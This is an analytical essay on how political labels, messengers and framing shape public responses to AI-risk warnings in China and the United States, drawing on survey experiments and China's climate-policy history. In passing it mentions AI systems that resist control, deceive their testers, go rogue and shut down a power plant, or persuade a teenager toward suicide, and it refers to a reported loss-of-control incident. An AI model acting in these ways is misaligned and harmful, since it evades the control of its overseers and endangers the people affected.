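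The most relevant media evidence for the baizuo claim may be Chinese state outlets' ridicule of a worry about AI. When taxi drivers feared that self-driving cars would take their jobs, state media compared such fears to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines two centuries ago, as The Star reports. The comparison shows contempt for people who worry about AI, but it mocks them as backward. The baizuo charge of pitying distant strangers to feel good about oneself does not fit a driver who fears for his own income.

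## Whether framing changes how AI risk is received

Lao Mein thought that people in China would take AI safety more seriously without its link to effective altruism. AE Studio made a similar claim about Republicans and left-wing messengers. Both claimed that a label makes people reject a warning they would otherwise consider. Opinion polls can't confirm this, because people who dislike the label may have other reasons to dismiss the warning, such as a job at an AI company or a low opinion of what AI can do. To measure the label's effect, researchers have to give similar people the same warning, with the label for some and without it for others.

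### How a label could lower belief

Someone who can't judge an argument about machine learning may judge the speaker instead, which can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, and that a cautious scientist would be 80 per cent likely to warn about it if it were and 20 per cent likely if it weren't. After the scientist's warning, the listener should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. If the speaker is a campaigner who would give the warning either way, it carries no information and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Calling a speaker a baizuo treats them as this kind of campaigner.

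Motivated reasoners, by contrast, feel that a conclusion threatens their group or their self-image, so they look for ways to avoid it and find flaws that they would have overlooked in a friend's argument. It should be possible to tell the two processes apart, because a motivated reasoner pays more attention and argues back, while a listener who judges an argument by who makes it stops paying attention.

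An experiment on labels has to keep the wording and arguments the same and change only what people know about the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) instead randomly gave AI experts one of four readings, including a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a *WIRED* article that did not discuss extinction. This is a sensible way to compare whole essays, but Russell and Aschenbrenner differ in reputation, argument and tone, so any of these could explain a difference between their readers.

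Reading that a speaker is biased may make people warier whatever the bias is, so researchers should also give some participants a warning with no political content. They should ask separately about the danger, the proposed policy and the speaker, because people can come to dislike a speaker without changing their minds about AI.

### Party labels

The experiment closest to these conditions is about economics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists disagree with, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind.

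Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen and a quarter read that AI models have biases that companies try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about the possible politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever politician they were more likely to dislike.

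With the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger party warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning removed 28 per cent of the effect (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). The milder party warning removed 23 per cent. The share of participants who changed their minds completely fell from 34.4 per cent to 22.1 per cent under the stronger warning. Both party warnings reduced the effect significantly more than the non-political one did, so general wariness doesn't explain the result.

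Participants who got the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that they were ignoring the chatbot. These results fit motivated reasoning better than the shortcut explanation. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and didn't depend on how strongly people identified with their party.

This is good evidence that a political label can weaken an argument, but the argument kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect. The label was also attached to a chatbot, and people may treat a human scientist differently. The topics matter too, because Americans have argued about taxes and immigration for decades, while the parties have only recently begun to divide over AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* attributes the early bipartisan support for AI policy in the United States partly to the lack of established party cues. Trump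 has since supplied one by calling fear of AI a left-wing hoax, so experiments from before September 2026 may underestimate a label's current effect.

An experiment that specified candidates' parties gave more encouraging results for AI regulation. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They randomly varied a hypothetical local candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's predictions of their own votes cautiously, and their institute campaigns against limits on state AI laws. The result still counts against the idea that Republicans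 reject any restriction on AI as left-wing, though it is easier to win support for protecting children than for preventing loss of control.

Toscano and Stone also showed people statements about AI without saying who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32 per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Since nobody saw a name, the differences must come from the statements. No second group saw the same statements with the names attached, so we don't know how much the pope's or the senator's name would have added to agreement.

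In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered an experiment in which participants think about either their economic or their cultural group, then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. If thinking about cultural identity changes the donations, political coding could affect how people respond to AI risk even when the message and the speaker stay the same. Wang planned to finish the experiment on 1 November 2026 and has not yet published results.

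### Changing the message

Advocates can also change the message while keeping the same messenger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines on 10,800 people in three experiments, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so they differed in content but were written in the same style.

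The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. These changes are modest, but readers didn't dismiss the message. They also didn't lose interest in present harms. In one experiment the extinction headlines seemed to lower the importance people gave to present harms by 0.42 points out of 10, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the next experiment. This weakens Timnit Gebru's charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, at least among the public. Politicians and donors could behave differently because they have to divide money between causes.

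*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans considered messages about existential risk the least compelling of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The study showed each of 1,063 participants 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trump voters and the oldest participants were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

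The two studies are compatible, because a message can persuade people a little even if they always prefer one about their children. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred, but they didn't measure what people believed afterwards or record whether anyone signed a petition. Their results also show that a theme's score can depend on a single sentence. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt reality, lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged zero.

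Trippenbach and colleagues describe an earlier five-country survey in which women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's negative effects than the average respondent. The best-known figures in AI safety are mostly men with good incomes, so people do not simply discount warnings from anyone unlike themselves.

### Chinese audiences and foreign criticism

No published experiment appears to test how Chinese respondents react to different versions of an AI-risk message, although one may exist in a Chinese-language journal. A researcher could easily run one by giving everyone the same paragraph about losing control of AI and attributing it at random to a Tsinghua professor, a Californian professor or a Californian professor whom Chinese users call a baizuo. Other versions could present the danger as a threat to the reader's family or to future generations, to test the complaint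 about motive. Wang calculates that about 267 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, roughly the size of the party label's effect on the conversations with ChatGPT.

Another version could mention American chip controls before the warning, to test the complaint about national interest. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a similar experiment on Americans. Some read a news article urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and others read one about the danger of an arms race.

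The nearest Chinese evidence concerns human rights and trade. Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, studied how Chinese citizens respond to foreign pressure over women's rights. He argues that such pressure can make people see the issue as a matter of defending the nation, and so become more satisfied with their government's behaviour. He found support for this in a survey experiment and in an analysis of Chinese state media, which can choose which foreign criticism to pass on. Amodei's essays would be easy to use selectively, since a state editor can quote his demand for chip controls and leave out his reasons for worrying about AI.

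But in another article, Gruffydd-Jones notes survey experiments in which people who learned of international criticism became *more* critical of their own government and wanted reform. Foreigners can also warn about AI without accusing China of anything, which they can't do when pressing it on human rights. Someone who says "none of us knows how to control these systems" is criticising every developer equally.

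*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2023) reports three survey experiments, conducted in China between 2019 and 2021, on reactions to American trade barriers. It argues that one country's protectionism makes people in the targeted country less supportive of free trade in general, as well as of trade with the country that imposed the barriers. If technology restrictions have a similar effect, chip controls could make Chinese people less willing to accept shared limits on AI, whoever proposes them, including other Chinese people.

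News of American failures may have the opposite effect. Gruffydd-Jones argues in *Call Me by Your Name* that Chinese state media reports of racial discrimination in the United States may also draw attention to rights that censors usually keep out of the news. Chinese coverage of the attack on Hugging Face could have worked the same way. The *Global Times* wanted to embarrass the United States, but it also told its readers about a real loss of control.

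### The climate precedent

People in China have argued before about whether a Western cause was a trap. Several Western governments blamed China for the weak result of the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, and Chinese publishers then released several books attacking low-carbon policy. The best known was Gou Hongyang's *Low-Carbon Plot* (低碳阴谋, 2010), which accused rich countries of using carbon to block the development of poorer ones. *In the Name of Carbon* (以碳之名, 2010) made a similar case.

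A more respectable version came from Ding Zhongli, a geologist and vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told a state television interviewer in 2010 that the rich countries' proposals would let their citizens keep emitting far more per person than Chinese people, and asked whether Chinese people counted as human beings. A listener could accept this complaint about fairness and still want to cut emissions.

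The state did not adopt these writers' views. It had published a national climate programme in 2007, the same year Hu Jintao used the phrase "ecological civilisation" (生态文明) in his report to the Communist Party's congress. The phrase entered the Party's constitution in 2012 and the state constitution in 2018. In 2020 Xi Jinping promised that China would be carbon neutral before 2060.

Several things changed between the books and Xi's promise. Thick smog covered Beijing in January 2013, and because much of it came from burning coal, measures against smog could also cut carbon. Chinese companies came to make more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, so other countries' climate policies brought them customers. In 2014 Xi and Barack Obama announced their countries' targets together, which made it harder to present China's as a concession. The cause also had a Chinese name, but that name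 was already in use when the books were published.

The accusation of a plot persisted in the Zhihu posts about Western environmentalists that Chenchen Zhang collected. Trump made the reverse accusation in 2012, writing that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American industry uncompetitive. China's climate policy went ahead anyway, so advocates may not need to win over the people who use "baizuo" as an insult if the government has its own reasons to act.

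AI safety has a similar early history, since Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control before the fiercest attacks on Anthropic. But Beijing residents could see and smell smog, while most people have never encountered an AI system that resists control, and a government can keep news of such incidents quiet. China can't sell restraint abroad as it sells solar panels, although it might sell testing tools or reliable agents. Renewable energy also reduces China's dependence on imported fuel, whereas slowing AI would conflict with its strategy. According to Lawfare, that strategy has aimed since 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

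The biggest difference between climate change and AI may be how fast they develop. China took thirteen years to go from its first national climate programme to its promise of carbon neutrality, and its emissions rose by more than a third between 2010 and 2023. A problem that grows over decades allows for that kind of delay. If the people who worry most about AI are right about its pace, an AI policy that takes as long to become serious will come too late.

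### Advice to advocates

Cutting the link with EA is the easiest step to recommend, but its effect is one of the hardest to assess because the link can only put off people who have heard of EA, and nobody has measured how many people in China have. If the EA label affects those people as the party label affected Americans, removing it would help noticeably but would not make an unconvincing case convincing. Advocates would also have to be open about the separation. HK01's writers used a planning chart from 2011 to attack Anthropic, and they would make much more of a connection that somebody had tried to hide. A reader of *AI Safety in China* sensibly advised Lao Mein that if he knew clearly why he rejected EA and still saw merit in AI safety, he could explain that reasoning to other people.

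Lao Mein thought the most promising approach was to pay people to work on alignment. He vaguely remembered that the best Chinese machine learning graduates started on more than $100,000 a year, and guessed that star researchers might cost a few million. But he thought people good enough for Western employers were available from about $30,000, so pay for a team of ten would start at about $300,000 a year. He expected the team to contribute to alignment research, but thought it more urgent to build a community that could influence elite opinion. Other readers suggested alignment departments within existing companies, or coding classes that would also introduce AI risk. The idea for the classes came from free English lessons that foreign religious groups had offered in Albania. This is a poor model for AI safety because people already compare the field to a cult.

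High pay would attract capable people, but some would care little about the problem. A participant in the LessWrong discussions noted complaints that earlier recruitment drives had brought in people who made no progress on the core of the problem. Yuyuan Tantian could easily attack American donors who paid Chinese engineers to work on restraining AI, whatever the engineers did. Chinese public money avoids this difficulty and already pays for most of the testing.

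The case for using engineering language and local experts is better. China's recent rules on AI agents use technical language, and Chinese scientists helped write the policies that led up to them, as one would expect if the advice worked. But AI was becoming much more capable when those scientists spoke up, and officials could also read about incidents abroad, so the rules can't be attributed entirely to who delivered the message. Foreign advocates should also be careful about recruiting local experts to deliver a message. If Andrew Yao read from someone else's script, he would no longer be an independent source, and his independence is much of what makes his warning informative.

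Using official slogans carries the greatest risk that the original problem will be lost. An advocate who asks for AI that is "safe and controllable" can get a hearing anywhere in the Chinese government, but a ministry can meet that request with content filters and domestic chips. Similarly, "ecological civilisation" covered forests, rivers and clean air as well as carbon, so officials could claim real successes while emissions kept rising.

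The same objection applies to the American advice to talk about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues expect worry about everyday harms to create political demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers. That may happen, but a voter who fears unemployment could be satisfied with retraining and a safety net, neither of which would reveal whether a model deceives its testers. Reframing helps alignment researchers only if the people it persuades then support measures against loss of control.

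Advocates may not need to change the subject, however. When Toscano and Stone asked voters about major fines for AI companies, 69 per cent supported them for a system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, and 70 per cent for a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. A specific loss of control therefore drew about as much support for fines as a teenager's death, even though "existential risk" came last among the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested. The questions were different, so this is only a hint that advocates could make the original problem concrete instead.

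Campaigners have better evidence of reach than of persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, together had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million. But established creators bring their own audiences, and a view doesn't show that anyone was convinced. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people about their beliefs before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are probably more open to the subject than most.

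Advocates who adapt their message to one country also have to consider who else will read it. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, AE Studio reports that worries about Chinese theft of intellectual property were particularly effective at conveying urgency to Republican policymakers. It recommends presenting alignment as a way to achieve lasting American technological dominance. The post is public, and a Chinese official who reads it will see AI safety given the same purpose that the *Global Times* attributes to it.
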